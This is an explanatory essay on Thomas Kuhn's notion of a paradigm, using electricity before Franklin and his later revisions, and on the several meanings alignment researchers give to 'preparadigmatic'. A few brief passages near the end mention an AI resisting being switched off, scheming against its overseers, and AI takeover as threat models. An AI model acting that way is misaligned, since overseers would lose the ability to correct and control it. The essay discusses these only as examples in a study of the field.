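# What alignment researchers mean by "preparadigmatic"

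## What Kuhn meant by science before a paradigm

AI alignment is research on making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue what their makers or users intend. Many alignment researchers call their field "preparadigmatic", a word they borrow from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962).

Kuhn (1922–1996) trained as a physicist, then moved to the history of science and later to philosophy. By his own account, the idea of a paradigm came out of the academic year 1958–59, which he spent at a research centre full of social scientists. Their open disagreement about which problems and methods were legitimate struck him, because astronomers, physicists, chemists and biologists mostly don't argue about this. He doubted that natural scientists had better answers to such questions, but they seemed to get on with their work without settling them. He explained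 this by proposing that the members of a mature science all take the same finished pieces of work as their models.

### The 1962 definition

Kuhn defines a paradigm in terms of "normal science", which is research based firmly on one or more past achievements that a particular community accepts for a time as the foundation for its further practice. Such an achievement is a paradigm if it is unprecedented enough to draw a lasting group of adherents away from rival ways of doing science, and open-ended enough to leave them all sorts of problems to solve. His examples include Newton's *Principia*, Lavoisier's chemistry and Benjamin Franklin's book on electricity.

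An achievement must have both properties to be a paradigm. A result that everyone admires but that leaves no problems to work on would not qualify, and neither would a rich list of open problems that wins nobody over from a rival school. A paradigm in this sense is a concrete achievement that includes law, theory, application and instruments together. Kuhn holds that the achievement comes before any rules or points of view that people abstract from it.

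Kuhn compares a scientific paradigm to a judge's decision in the common law, which later judges extend and sharpen as new cases come up. The ordinary meaning of the word is slightly misleading, because a paradigm in Latin grammar, such as *amo, amas, amat*, is a pattern that students repeat with other verbs. A new scientific paradigm has solved only a few problems, perhaps none of them completely, and most of its success is still a promise. Normal science is the work of fulfilling that promise. Kuhn calls this work mopping up, and thinks it occupies most scientists for their whole careers. They measure more precisely the facts that the paradigm has shown to be revealing, look for places where they can compare theory with observation, and work out whatever the theory left vague.

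Kuhn calls the problems of normal science "puzzles". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn* explains that he chose the word because someone doing a crossword or a chess problem expects a reasonable chance of solving it, expects success to depend mainly on their own ability, and already knows roughly what a solution looks like.

### Electricity before Franklin

Kuhn's most detailed example of research without a paradigm is electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, though he also touches on optics before Newton. There were almost as many views about the nature of electricity as there were important experimenters, among whom he names Hauksbee, Gray, Desaguliers, Du Fay, Nollet, Watson and Franklin. Most of them read one another's books, and all drew on some version of the mechanical philosophy of the day, which explained nature by particles in motion. Even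 so, their theories had no more than a family resemblance.

Electricians, as they called themselves, disagreed about which effects were basic, and each school struggled with or postponed effects that another school started from. One school started from attraction and the generation of electricity by friction. Its members tended to explain repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound, and they put off studying conduction, which Gray had only recently discovered, for as long as they could. A smaller group treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic but did no better with conduction. A third group started from conduction. They described electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, while their rivals described it as an "effluvium" that streams out of non-conductors. The fluid theorists had trouble explaining a number of attractions and repulsions.

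Kuhn argues that fact-gathering also suffers without a paradigm, or at least a candidate for one, because every fact that could bear on a subject looks about as relevant as every other, and nobody has a reason to seek out information that is hard to get. People therefore collect whatever is easy to find, from casual observation and from crafts such as medicine and metallurgy. He calls the result a morass. The seventeenth-century compilations in the style of Francis Bacon set heating by mixture, which later turned out to be revealing, next to the warmth of dung heaps, which long remained too complicated for theory. They also leave out details that later proved important. Almost none of the early "histories" of electricity mention that chaff, once a rubbed glass rod has attracted it, bounces off again. The bounce is electrical repulsion, but it went unrecorded because it seemed mechanical at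 the time.

This is also how Kuhn explains where schools come from. Nobody can interpret a collection of facts without some prior belief about which of them matter. If that belief isn't already implicit in the facts, people take it from a current metaphysics, a neighbouring science, or an accident of their own history. Different people therefore start from different beliefs. Kuhn expects this divergence and is surprised that it ever largely disappears in the sciences.

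### The Leyden jar and what followed

In electricity, the schools converged because the narrow interest of one of them led to a discovery. Several theorists who thought electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it. In the mid-1740s at least two investigators independently invented the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores electric charge and releases it as a shock. Kuhn thinks someone exploring nature at random might never have found it. The fluid theory was not obviously a good one at the time, since it could barely explain the already known attractions and repulsions.

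Franklin worked on the Leyden jar from almost the beginning of his electrical research. He explained, roughly, that charging the jar adds electrical fluid to one side of the glass and drives an equal amount off the other. Kuhn considers this explanation the most effective of the arguments that made Franklin's theory a paradigm. Yet the theory never quite accounted for why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, which is hard to explain if a negative charge is just a shortage of fluid. More generally, Kuhn argues that a theory has to seem better than its competitors to win acceptance, but that no theory ever explains all the facts it could be tested against.

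The other schools then faded, as some of their members converted and the profession ignored the rest. Franklin recalled that Nollet, the most influential electrician on the Continent at mid-century, lived to see himself the last of his sect, except for one pupil. Once electricians stopped arguing about fundamentals, they no longer had to restate them in every book. They could study a few chosen effects persistently, with equipment built for the purpose.

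Coulomb's law of electrical force shows what this made possible. To find the law, Coulomb had to know beforehand what was worth measuring, as well as measure it carefully. People who had earlier tried to weigh electrical forces on ordinary pan balances had found no simple regularity. Coulomb built special apparatus to measure the force between point charges. According to Kuhn, he did so because electricians had by then recognised that every particle of the electric fluid acts on every other at a distance, and the force between such particles was the only one he could safely expect to be a simple function of distance.

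In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed a version of Franklin's theory with two electric fluids instead of one, and electricians remained split over it for many years. But they soon concluded that no experiment could distinguish the two versions, and both camps carried on with the research that Franklin's work had opened up. The consensus Kuhn has in mind is therefore a loose one, in which electricians agreed about what to work on and how to work on it but still disagreed about how many electric fluids there are.

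Kuhn dates the change to between 1740 and 1780. Electricians added few new kinds of phenomena to their lists in the fifty years after 1740, so new data doesn't explain it. Yet the writings of Cavendish, Coulomb and Volta seem to him further from those of Gray, Du Fay and even Franklin than those earlier writings are from the sixteenth century's. Franklin's successors also increasingly wrote articles for other electricians, whereas he had written a book for anyone interested in the subject.

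Kuhn suggests that disagreements like those in early electrical research also marked the study of heat before Black, chemistry before Boyle and Boerhaave, and historical geology before Hutton. He leaves open which parts of social science have got past that stage. He exempts mathematics and astronomy, whose first paradigms are prehistoric, and fields such as biochemistry, which formed when mature specialties divided and recombined. His evidence is more limited than his confident narrative implies. He drew it only from the physical sciences, partly, he says, because he was competent to discuss them, and he admits that attaching a single name like Franklin's to a long episode is an "unfortunate simplification". He also tells the story knowing which school won, which an electrician in 1735 would have had no good way of predicting when choosing whether to join the fluid school.

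### Second thoughts

In the book's preface, Kuhn calls his distinction between the pre- and post-paradigm periods "much too schematic". He writes that each of the competing schools in the early period is guided by something much like a paradigm, and that two paradigms can sometimes coexist peacefully in the later period, though he thinks this is rare. He adds that having a paradigm is "not quite a sufficient criterion" for the change from one period to the other.

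In Kuhn's example of electricity research before Franklin, fluid theorists already used their theory to decide which experiments were worth doing. Franklin's paradigm later served the same purpose for all electricians, and did so far more effectively. The difference was therefore one of reach and effectiveness, which is much smaller than the difference between having a paradigm and having none.

A second problem was the word "paradigm" itself. James Conant, the president of Harvard who had introduced Kuhn to the history of science, anticipated this in a letter of June 1961, which Kindi quotes in *Kuhn's Paradigms*. He feared that people would dismiss Kuhn as the man who had used the word as "a magic verbal wand to explain everything".

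The best-known count of the ways Kuhn used "paradigm" is by Margaret Masterman of the Cambridge Language Research Unit, who admired *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* and compiled a subject index to it. In the 1969 Postscript to the second edition, Kuhn reported that she had found at least twenty-two different uses. But in her paper in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), Masterman lists twenty-one and remarks that there may be more. Kuhn cited the paper while it was still in press, so he may have seen a different version or made a mistake. The senses on her list include a textbook, a myth, an analogy, a machine-tool factory and an anomalous pack of cards.

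Masterman sorts Kuhn's uses of "paradigm" into three main groups. In some passages a paradigm is a metaphysical outlook, a whole way of seeing. In others it is sociological, meaning an achievement that a community recognises or the set of habits that goes with it. In others it is an artefact, such as an instrument or a classic text, that people can use to solve puzzles. Masterman argues that the artefact sense has to be primary, because nobody can solve a puzzle without an artefact. On her account, a new science begins with a trick that works and the insight that it applies in that field. The explicit theory nearly always comes long afterwards.

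### The two senses of 1969

Kuhn attributed most of the variety in his uses of "paradigm" to loose writing and thought he could remove it by editing. That left two senses he wanted to distinguish. In the wide sense, a paradigm is everything the members of a scientific community share, such as beliefs, values and techniques. In the narrow sense, it is one part of what they share, the concrete solved problems they use as models for solving others. He considered the narrow sense deeper, at least philosophically, and renamed these solved problems "exemplars".

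Kuhn proposed the term "disciplinary matrix" for the wide sense of "paradigm". He described four kinds of component and did not claim that the list was complete.

- Symbolic generalisations are the formulas that members use without dispute, such as f = ma, or Ohm's law in the form I = V/R. They give people a place to attach logic and mathematics. Some of them double as definitions: to accept Ohm's law, physicists had to change what they meant by "current" and "resistance", which is Kuhn's explanation of why they fought it so hard.
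- Models range from firm beliefs (heat is the kinetic energy of the parts of a body) to helpful pictures (gas molecules behave like tiny billiard balls). Members usually share these but do not have to, as with nineteenth-century chemists who disagreed about atoms.
- Values include accuracy, a preference for quantitative predictions, simplicity and consistency. Two people can hold the same value and apply it differently. Einstein found the inconsistency of the early quantum theory insupportable, while Bohr expected normal research to clear it up.
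- Exemplars are the problem-solutions that students meet in laboratories, in examinations and at the ends of textbook chapters, plus some from the research literature.

Exemplars need the most explanation, because it is easy to mistake them for mere practice. Kuhn starts from a familiar complaint. A student reads a chapter, understands it perfectly, and then cannot do the problems at the end. What is missing? The student knows that f = ma, but Kuhn points out that this is only the sketch of a law, and physicists have to rewrite it for each situation before they can calculate anything. For a falling body it becomes

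mg = m(d²s/dt²)

and for a simple pendulum it becomes

mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²)

where s is the distance fallen, l is the length of the pendulum and θ its angle from the vertical. Kuhn claims that physicists share few rules, explicit or implicit, for getting from the sketch to these forms. The student gets there by learning to see a new problem as *like* one that he or she has already met, and learns that by working through examples.

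Researchers do the same thing, and Kuhn illustrates this with a chain of three results. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, whatever the angle, and he learned to see this as like a pendulum whose weight sits at a single point. Huygens then treated a real, extended pendulum as a collection of Galileo's point-pendulums, and supposed that the bonds between them could be released in mid-swing. Each point would then rise on its own, but their common centre of gravity would climb only to the height from which it had fallen. Daniel Bernoulli worked out how fast water leaves a hole in a tank by treating the particles of water like the parts of Huygens's pendulum. All three relied on a single principle, "actual descent equals potential ascent", but Kuhn argues that those words are almost useless to anyone who has not worked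 through the cases.

An exemplar can therefore hold a research tradition together when a list of agreed beliefs might not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an exemplar suggests new puzzles, suggests ways to approach them, and serves as the standard for judging proposed solutions.

### Whose paradigm?

The Postscript also fixes a circular definition in the original argument. In 1962 Kuhn defined a paradigm as what a scientific community shares, and a scientific community as the people who share a paradigm. He now says that one should first identify the community, by looking at who attends the same conferences, who sends drafts to whom and who cites whom, and then ask what its members have in common. He expects these communities to have perhaps a hundred members each. On this account, a paradigm belongs primarily to a group of practitioners rather than to a subject matter.

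This let Kuhn answer an objection from the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that science advances by bold conjecture and criticism. Popper granted that Kuhn's pattern of one ruling theory at a time fits astronomy fairly well, but argued that it does not fit the theory of matter. At least three kinds of theory had competed there since antiquity, with constant and fruitful discussion among their supporters. Kuhn accepted that history, but replied that until about 1920 no scientific community had the theory of matter as its special subject. Instead, many groups of specialists used such theories as tools and did not need to choose the same ones.

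The reply is fair up to a point, but it makes whether a field counts as "pre-paradigm" depend on where one draws the boundary of the community, and the name of a subject is a poor guide to that boundary. Kuhn concedes that even "electricity" and "heat", which he had treated as the names of communities in 1962, often do not identify one.

### What is left of "pre-paradigm"

Kuhn accepted that "pre-paradigm period" is the wrong name for the time when schools compete, since every school already has a paradigm. He writes in the Postscript that the passage to maturity need not be associated with the first acquisition of a paradigm, and that he had come to think it should not be. Members of the early schools share the same sorts of things as members of a mature science, but the nature of the paradigm changes. A mature paradigm identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solution, and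 guarantees that a truly clever practitioner will succeed. Normal science is possible only with a paradigm of that kind.

In *Reflections on my Critics*, his reply in the 1970 volume, Kuhn goes further and gladly gives up the phrases "pre-paradigm period" and "post-paradigm period". He thinks they helped make a paradigm look like a quasi-mystical property that, like charisma, transforms whoever catches it. But he stands by his description of the process. A number of schools compete, then usually somebody produces a notable achievement, and most or all of the rivals disappear.

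In the same reply, Kuhn sets four conditions that a field's theory and technique must meet before the field counts as mature. Practitioners must be able to derive concrete predictions about some range of natural phenomena. For some interesting part of that range, the predictions must succeed consistently. Kuhn contrasts Ptolemy's astronomy, which always gave the positions of the planets within known limits of error, with astrology, whose practitioners mostly could not tell in advance which predictions would come true. The predictive techniques must also be rooted in a theory that justifies them, explains their limits and suggests how to improve them. Finally, improving them must be hard enough to demand real talent. Kuhn admits that these conditions amount to a description of a good scientific theory. He calls fields that yield testable conclusions but keep starting afresh "proto-sciences",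 and includes among them electricity before the middle of the eighteenth century and many of the social sciences of his own day.

So after 1969, someone who calls a field "pre-paradigm" in Kuhn's sense can still be making a definite claim. The claim is that several schools compete over the subject, and none of them has the kind of paradigm that supplies puzzles its members can expect to solve. This can be true even if the schools have theories, methods and results they are proud of, as the electricians of the 1730s did.

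Kuhn and Masterman disagree about fields with too many paradigms. Masterman complained that Kuhn had failed to distinguish these from fields with no paradigm at all. In "multiple-paradigm science", as she called it, each technique defines its own sub-field, where people solve puzzles and make progress, sometimes with quite advanced technology. But every sub-field is narrower than the subject people care about, and the sub-fields define their terms in conflicting ways, so the argument over fundamentals continues and the subject as a whole makes no long-run progress. She thought psychology, the social sciences and the information sciences of the 1960s were in this state, and she held that by Kuhn's own criteria each sub-field, taken separately, was already full science. For Kuhn, that kind of puzzle-solving comes only after a field matures. He could still treat each sub-field as a small mature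 community, but then it is unclear what larger field remains immature.

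## How alignment writers define the word, and how to tell their meanings apart

Kuhn gave up the phrase "pre-paradigm period" in 1970, but alignment researchers still often call their field preparadigmatic. Those who define the word give different definitions, some of which don't come from Kuhn.

### Explicit definitions

A guide for newcomers to AI safety, a term it uses to mean alignment, takes its definition of "preparadigmatic" from the American Psychological Association (APA) and does not mention Kuhn. By this definition, a preparadigmatic science is at a primitive stage and has not yet achieved a paradigm or reached a consensus about the true nature of its subject and how to approach it. The guide then restates this more narrowly, as the lack of any universally agreed description of the alignment problem. If every alignment researcher agreed on what the problem is but not on how to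 approach it, the field would still be preparadigmatic by the APA's definition, but not by the guide's restatement.

The same author also describes several "paradigms" inside this preparadigmatic field. One is the early theoretical work on intelligence and agency at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Another is "prosaic" alignment, whose supporters thought that highly capable AI could come from existing methods, without a breakthrough in the understanding of intelligence. Kuhn held a similar view of paradigms from 1969 on, when he accepted that every competing school has one, so the description is less contradictory than it sounds. The author thinks the variety may help, since people who formulate the problem differently will work on different ways AI could fail. The author adds that some people prefer the word "non-paradigmatic", because the nature of the problem may never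 be settled well enough for the field to converge.

Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024) also use the word to describe disagreement about the problem in *AI Safety Atlas*, a textbook from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). In the section *AI Safety is Challenging*, which doesn't cite Kuhn, they call the field preparadigmatic and explain that researchers disagree on the core problems, the difficulties and the main threat models (accounts of how AI could lead to catastrophe). Some researchers think an AI takeover is more likely, while others emphasise a gradual loss of human control. They add that some researchers see little use in others' agendas, and attribute this to the disagreement about the problem. That may be partly right, but two people who fear the same catastrophe can still disagree about whether a given experiment helps to prevent it.

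Dovetail is a research group in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what intelligence and agency are. Its wiki entry *Pre-paradigmatic* does credit Kuhn, and defines the word as the lack of a generally agreed set of concepts, theories, methods and so on that researchers use to make progress. But Dovetail adds that there is a generally agreed cluster of phenomena and problems for which agent foundations is trying to find a paradigm. This appears to contradict both the newcomers' guide and the CeSIA textbook.

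An essay about disagreements in alignment expresses doubt that a paradigm will emerge by itself, although the prefix "pre" suggests that one is on its way. In most sciences, the essay argues, rival frameworks make different predictions, experiments contradict some of them, and researchers converge without anyone organising it. Alignment researchers disagree largely about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across a range of domains, and they cannot yet experiment on it. They also disagree about how much weaker systems can teach them about AGI, so an experiment that settles a question for an optimist may leave a pessimist unconvinced.

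The essay's author therefore wants researchers to deliberately write down, attack and debate at conferences the assumptions behind each research agenda. But the author avoids calling this goal "paradigmatic", because the word suggests something too narrow and rigid. The author wants researchers to agree on whether an agenda would help to align AGI if it succeeded. Two researchers could agree that it would and still bet on different agendas. One reader objected that everything depends on whether evidence from weaker systems carries over to AGI. If it does, researchers can collect that evidence and discard the theories that fit it badly. The reader also expected this to become more plausible as AI systems get closer to AGI.

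The essay doesn't mention Kuhn. Its main example of convergence is the move from classical to quantum mechanics, in which one paradigm replaced another. The electricians' convergence on Franklin's theory would be a closer comparison, because they had no shared paradigm to replace.

### Uses from 2025 and 2026

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that critics of their company, Mechanize, offered "no standard argument to respond to" and had no single text that unified the AI safety community. A 2026 reply to their essay concedes that people who expect AI to cause human extinction argue for it in very different ways. Its author doesn't take this as much evidence against the risk, on the grounds that AI safety is a preparadigmatic field, though the disagreement does make the author wary of assigning high probabilities to doom. The reply uses "preparadigmatic"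 to mean that the field lacks a common argument and to explain why nobody should expect one yet. That explanation seems fair, but it doesn't show that any of the separate arguments is sound, since a young field can produce many bad arguments as easily as good ones.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) applies "preparadigmatic" to a neighbouring field, AGI forecasting. Citing Kuhn, the paper defines a preparadigmatic field as one whose members don't agree on which questions to ask, what to accept as evidence or how to interpret what they observe. It later says the field may be in a "Kuhnian crisis". Kuhn used "crisis" for a loss of confidence in an existing paradigm after researchers have failed to solve some of its puzzles, so a field that has never had a paradigm can't be in crisis in his sense.

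Jang, in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, also credits Kuhn and gives the strictest definition. In Jang's summary, a preparadigmatic field has not yet settled on any shared framework, so a field that shares even a borrowed or mediocre one does not qualify. Jang reports that the researcher Lee Sharkey reasons this way about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Sharkey says it was never preparadigmatic, because it inherited a framework from computational neuroscience.

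Some writers don't use the word and write as if alignment already had a paradigm. *What just happened?* (2026), a post by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes a "partial paradigm shift" towards pragmatic, empirical work that began around the time of OpenAI's founding, and refers to the "current failed paradigm". Someone who thinks alignment has a paradigm may be as unhappy with the field as someone who calls it preparadigmatic.

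### A comment that notices Kuhn's two senses

In one forum discussion, a participant tried to sort alignment research into "paradigmatic" and "pre-paradigmatic" work. The first group contained work on interpreting neural networks and on bias and generalisation in machine learning. The second contained agent foundations and Paul Christiano's iterated amplification, a proposal to build more capable systems by combining many that imitate people.

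Unusually, the commenter who answered quoted a summary of Kuhn's wide and narrow senses of "paradigm". The commenter agreed that the first group was paradigmatic, because the "tribe" of machine learning researchers supported it. But the commenter argued that the second group also had a tribe, among effective altruists (who try to work out how to do the most good) and rationalists (the community around the forum LessWrong), and that agent foundations and iterated amplification were paradigmatic within that tribe.

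This is in the spirit of Kuhn's Postscript, which also starts from the community. But the commenter quotes both senses and uses only the wide one. Applying the narrow sense would require naming a solved problem that people in agent foundations use as a model for solving others. Having a tribe is also an easy test to pass, since every school of electricians in the 1730s had adherents.

These texts are useful because they define the word explicitly, but they cannot show how common each meaning is, since people who define a word may differ from people who just use it. A writer from outside effective altruism reported seeing the claim that the whole field is preparadigmatic almost only on LessWrong, its sister site the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, and in courses and research agendas from the same circles. If this one person's impression is right, even a representative sample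 would mostly describe one community's habits. One LessWrong writer doubted, in a dialogue posted there, that people on the site share a meaning at all.

### Three questions

When someone calls alignment preparadigmatic, three questions help to show what they mean:

1. What does the speaker say is missing?
2. What discovery would make the speaker withdraw the word?
3. What does the speaker want done about it?

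Asking what is missing is rarely enough, because people tend to name several things at once, as the APA does. Asking what would change the speaker's mind makes them choose between those things. None of the writers above says outright what would change their mind, so a reader has to infer it from their complaints and recommendations.

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay from December 2024, John Wentworth writes that he had hoped the field would pass from preparadigmatic to paradigmatic and then progress much faster. He now sees "some degree of paradigm formation", but says his hope is basically dead. He thinks the approaches that spread were aimed at easy problems rather than the ones that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives. So the paradigm Wentworth hoped for required researchers to agree on an approach to the problems he considers decisive, not just to agree on an approach.

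The remedy a writer proposes can also show that their meaning is unclear. Leo Gao calls alignment "largely preparadigmatic", infers that it may well need a paradigm shift before it can make substantial progress, and suggests studying how far past shifts depended on incremental improvements. For Kuhn, a paradigm shift replaces one paradigm with another, but a preparadigmatic field has no shared paradigm to replace. Gao could mean that alignment needs its first shared paradigm, in which case one of the existing lines of work might grow into it, as the fluid theory of electricity did. Or Gao could mean that researchers need to abandon assumptions most of them already share, in which case continuing the existing work might not help much.

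The remedy also depends on why the important work isn't getting done. The commenter who quoted Kuhn's two senses distinguished the worry that institutions have no incentive to tackle the right questions from the worry that they lack the right tools. A funder could address the first by paying people to work on those questions, but the lack of tools would remain even if everyone had good intentions and plenty of money.

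Applied to alignment writing, the three questions separate five meanings:

- **No agreed problem.** Researchers describe the alignment problem differently, and the speaker would withdraw the word if they came to agree on a description.
- **No shared methods or standards.** Researchers can't judge one another's work by common criteria, and the word would stop applying once they could.
- **No shared model achievement.** No solved problem serves everyone as an exemplar, and the speaker is waiting for a result that rival schools start to build on.
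- **No unifying theory.** Results remain disconnected, and the speaker wants a theory that explains how they fit together.
- **No adequate paradigm.** Researchers already share a paradigm, but the speaker thinks it can't do the job and wants a better one.

One speaker can mean several of these at once. The fifth meaning doesn't fit the prefix "pre-", and someone who means it would do better to say that the paradigm is bad.

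### The test applied to Dovetail's entry

Dovetail lists concepts, theories and methods as things researchers have not agreed on. The lack of agreed methods is the second meaning. The lack of agreed theories comes close to the fourth, although a field could agree on several separate theories without having one that unifies them. The lack of agreed concepts could fit either meaning. Dovetail doesn't mention a model achievement, so it neither asserts nor denies the third meaning, unless the "etc" at the end of its list is meant to cover one. The fifth meaning doesn't fit, because Dovetail describes agent foundations as still looking for a paradigm.

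Dovetail's entry also denies the first meaning, at least in its strong form, because it says that people broadly agree on which phenomena and problems need a paradigm. But a "cluster" of problems is much looser than an agreed statement of the alignment problem. People can agree, for example, that it matters whether an AI would resist being switched off, yet disagree about whether this is the central difficulty or a symptom of something else. That may be enough to reconcile the entry with the CeSIA textbook, which describes disagreement about which problems are *core*. The two may also be describing different communities. Specialists in agent foundations could agree on a list of problems that researchers elsewhere in AI safety would not have chosen.

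Under Dovetail's definition, a field stops being preparadigmatic when it has concepts, theories and methods that researchers *use to make progress*, so an agreed glossary would not be enough. A definition of "agent" would count towards this if people in the field started proving things with it. A single impressive theorem would count only if others took up its concepts or its method of proof, which is roughly how Kuhn thinks an exemplar works.

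Dovetail says this situation is why it describes many of its research problems as finding definitions, or as "deconfusion", which means making a vague question clear enough to study. Kuhn's account of Ohm's law fits that plan poorly, because physicists did not settle their terms before they accepted the law. The fluid theorists of electricity are a more encouraging precedent, because their poor concept of electricity still led them to the Leyden jar. A definition of an agent could likewise help researchers find something to prove or build, even if they later dropped the definition.

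## First meaning: researchers do not agree on the problem

A 2021 essay on LessWrong contrasts AI alignment with complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory different kinds of problem take to solve. Complexity theorists rarely need to know who wrote a paper to see where it belongs. Most papers contain one of a few familiar kinds of result, such as a proof that no algorithm can beat a certain speed, and anyone with basic training knows how such results help to define and separate classes of problems. In alignment, according to the essay, the best way to place a new post is to look at who wrote it and pick out some keywords, which usually link it to a school such as Paul Christiano's or MIRI's. The author concludes that alignment, unlike complexity theory, is not paradigmatic in Kuhn's sense.

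### Two terms left open

One formulation of the alignment task is "Make AIs well-behaved," with both terms left vague on purpose. "AIs" means whatever AI systems people end up building, and "well-behaved" means whatever people want those systems to do. Researchers can then define one of the terms, explore what a definition implies, or assume a definition of each and try to solve the resulting problem.

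Exploration is still needed after people define a problem, because the definition's consequences aren't all obvious. Suppose someone decides that a well-behaved AI must reason sensibly about a world that includes the AI itself. They still have to find out what that requires, and much of MIRI's work on "embedded agency" is an attempt to do so.

Whether a proposal counts as a solution depends heavily on how the terms in the problem are defined. For example, iterated amplification is a candidate solution if "AIs" means deep learning models that answer questions and "well-behaved" means answering as HCH would. HCH is an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies.

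If "AIs" means deep reinforcement learning systems, and "well-behaved" means fitting the human behaviour they observe, an impossibility result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann applies. Behaviour alone can't reveal what a person wants, even with a preference for simple explanations, because the same actions fit someone who pursues a goal perfectly and someone who pursues the opposite goal as badly as possible. A reader who missed the difference in assumptions could mistake this result for a refutation of iterated amplification.

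The author thinks researchers can work on solutions before settling the terms, but should state the partial answers that any solution already assumes. The two terms also aren't independent. For example, the problem of "inner alignment", that a trained system may end up with a different goal from the one it was trained on, only makes sense if AIs are systems that learn by gradual optimisation. Rohin Shah similarly proposed that alignment work should rest on both a model of how AI will develop and a model of how it will go wrong, and complained that some earlier work supplied only one.

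Definitions of success can differ a lot even among people who worry about the same systems. *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, a set of notes on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, requires that people be able to get a significant portion of the benefits of superintelligence from superintelligent AI agents. By that definition, never building such agents would not solve the problem. Someone who only wants to prevent a catastrophe might be happy with that outcome.

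### The case against a single paradigm

The 2021 essay says alignment should have paradigms but opposes squeezing the whole field into one. There seem to be only two straightforward ways to squeeze it into one.

One option is to fix the meanings of "AIs" and "well-behaved" and require everyone to use them. This would give researchers a well-defined setting to work in. But the author thinks nobody knows enough to choose the meanings yet, especially for "well-behaved". The author also expects that the field would stop valuing research on the terms themselves, so researchers could make steady progress on the wrong problem.

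The other is to base the field on an abstraction such as agency, in the hope that anyone who fully understood it would no longer find aligning AI hard. Computer science is a good precedent for this kind of paradigm. Computer scientists use the Turing machine, an idealised computer, to explain computation, and study what it and other equivalent or weaker models can compute. But computation is an abstraction, whereas alignment researchers are trying to solve a specific problem. The author argues that a field's original paradigm usually can't handle the questions that later scientists consider fundamental. Replacing it takes decades at best, and advanced AI may arrive sooner.

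Kuhn's electricians fit that timescale, since they took about four decades to reach even their first shared paradigm. But the argument only counts against relying on agency research alone. The author considers this research valuable and places it among the attempts to say what "well-behaved" means.

One commenter thought that alignment was more like engineering than science or mathematics, and that many paradigms coexist in engineering. Programmers can design a system around loops or around recursion (procedures that call themselves), and either can do what the other does. The commenter wrote that it would be bad if people who prefer one always had to talk in terms of the other.

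### Does anyone want to hurry?

Another commenter replied that the essay was itself an attempt to make alignment paradigmatic, since it proposes several paradigms and a structure to hold them together. The commenter also argued that being paradigmatic is a matter of degree. In their view, research forms clusters that are more or less organised, people draw the boundaries of fields partly around those clusters, and some clusters are in a grey area. A 2023 survey of the field, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, similarly calls it "only-partially paradigmatic".

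The essay's author agreed with most of this, and said the final rewrite was meant to hint that this was the right way to make the field paradigmatic. But the author separated two claims that the commenter had combined. The first is that alignment needs a paradigm for each term, and that a paradigm for solving the problem would follow from those. This would be true however mature the field was, because the field focuses on solving a problem. The second is that it is too early to choose those paradigms. This could stop being true as researchers learn more.

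The commenter also found the essay too abstract and asked what anyone should do differently, such as whether people should stop writing books like Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which could become the paradigm that everyone follows. The author answered that people should separate the assumptions in such proposals about AIs from those about good behaviour, which would show where they disagree. That seems to me the most useful part of the exchange, because readers can do this with existing work before researchers reach any agreement.

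A third commenter doubted that anyone held the view the essay argued against. In this commenter's experience, people call alignment preparadigmatic to explain why the field is confusing and hard to navigate, without demanding a paradigm soon. The author conceded that the demand had come up only in private conversations.

A public version appeared the next year, when PabloAMC (2022) wrote in *The role of academia in AI Safety* that people believe the field is preparadigmatic but "we have to get over it, or risk building castles in the air". PabloAMC wanted concrete subproblems and peer-reviewed papers, and thought a lack of concreteness might be keeping extraordinary researchers away. But PabloAMC was happy for the field to have many paradigms, so this isn't quite the position the 2021 essay attacks.

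Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied that it would be great to have well-defined, widely accepted problems that meaningfully help reduce the risk, and that the field already had them to some extent. He added that "you can't just wish that into existence" and that nobody had chosen to be preparadigmatic. Byrnes is right that a field can't decide to have a good problem statement, but it can reward people for looking for one, and PabloAMC did suggest putting more effort into defining subproblems.

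### Competing problems under one name

Writers on alignment still complain that the target is unclear. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the usual description of the task, making AI systems act according to human intentions or values, "underdetermines the problem" because it doesn't specify which values, or whose. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) finds no agreed meaning for "value alignment", and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that alignment can refer to different targets.

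These complaints are all about what the 2021 essay calls "well-behaved". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, argue that people disagree about the other term as well. They ask what researchers are trying to align and what they are trying to align it with, and distinguish three ideals by their answers:

| Ideal | What people want to align | With what |
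| --- | --- | --- |
| Task reliability | An AI system's behaviour on particular tasks | Its developers' intentions |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems in the settings where people use them | An outside standard of what is good for society |
| Takeover avoidance | Whatever a future, highly capable AI optimises for | Targets that don't involve taking over |

A recommender system that maximises clicks, as its designers wanted, may achieve task reliability but fail at social judiciousness because it makes its users addicted or polarised. Reducing a language model's tendency to make things up helps limit misinformation, but someone worried about takeover may object that it also makes the model more competent, and perhaps better at scheming against its overseers. If Jha and colleagues are right, researchers who disagree about the problem may undo one another's work.

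An intervention can advance one of the three ideals and set back another, but Jha and colleagues go too far when they infer from this that no single ideal could unify them. People who want a car to be both cheap and safe face the same kind of trade-off and can still share an idea of a good car. Jha and colleagues also claim that researchers who prefer another ideal to takeover avoidance must find a takeover implausible, since almost nobody wants one. But a researcher might find a takeover plausible and think current work can't do much about it.

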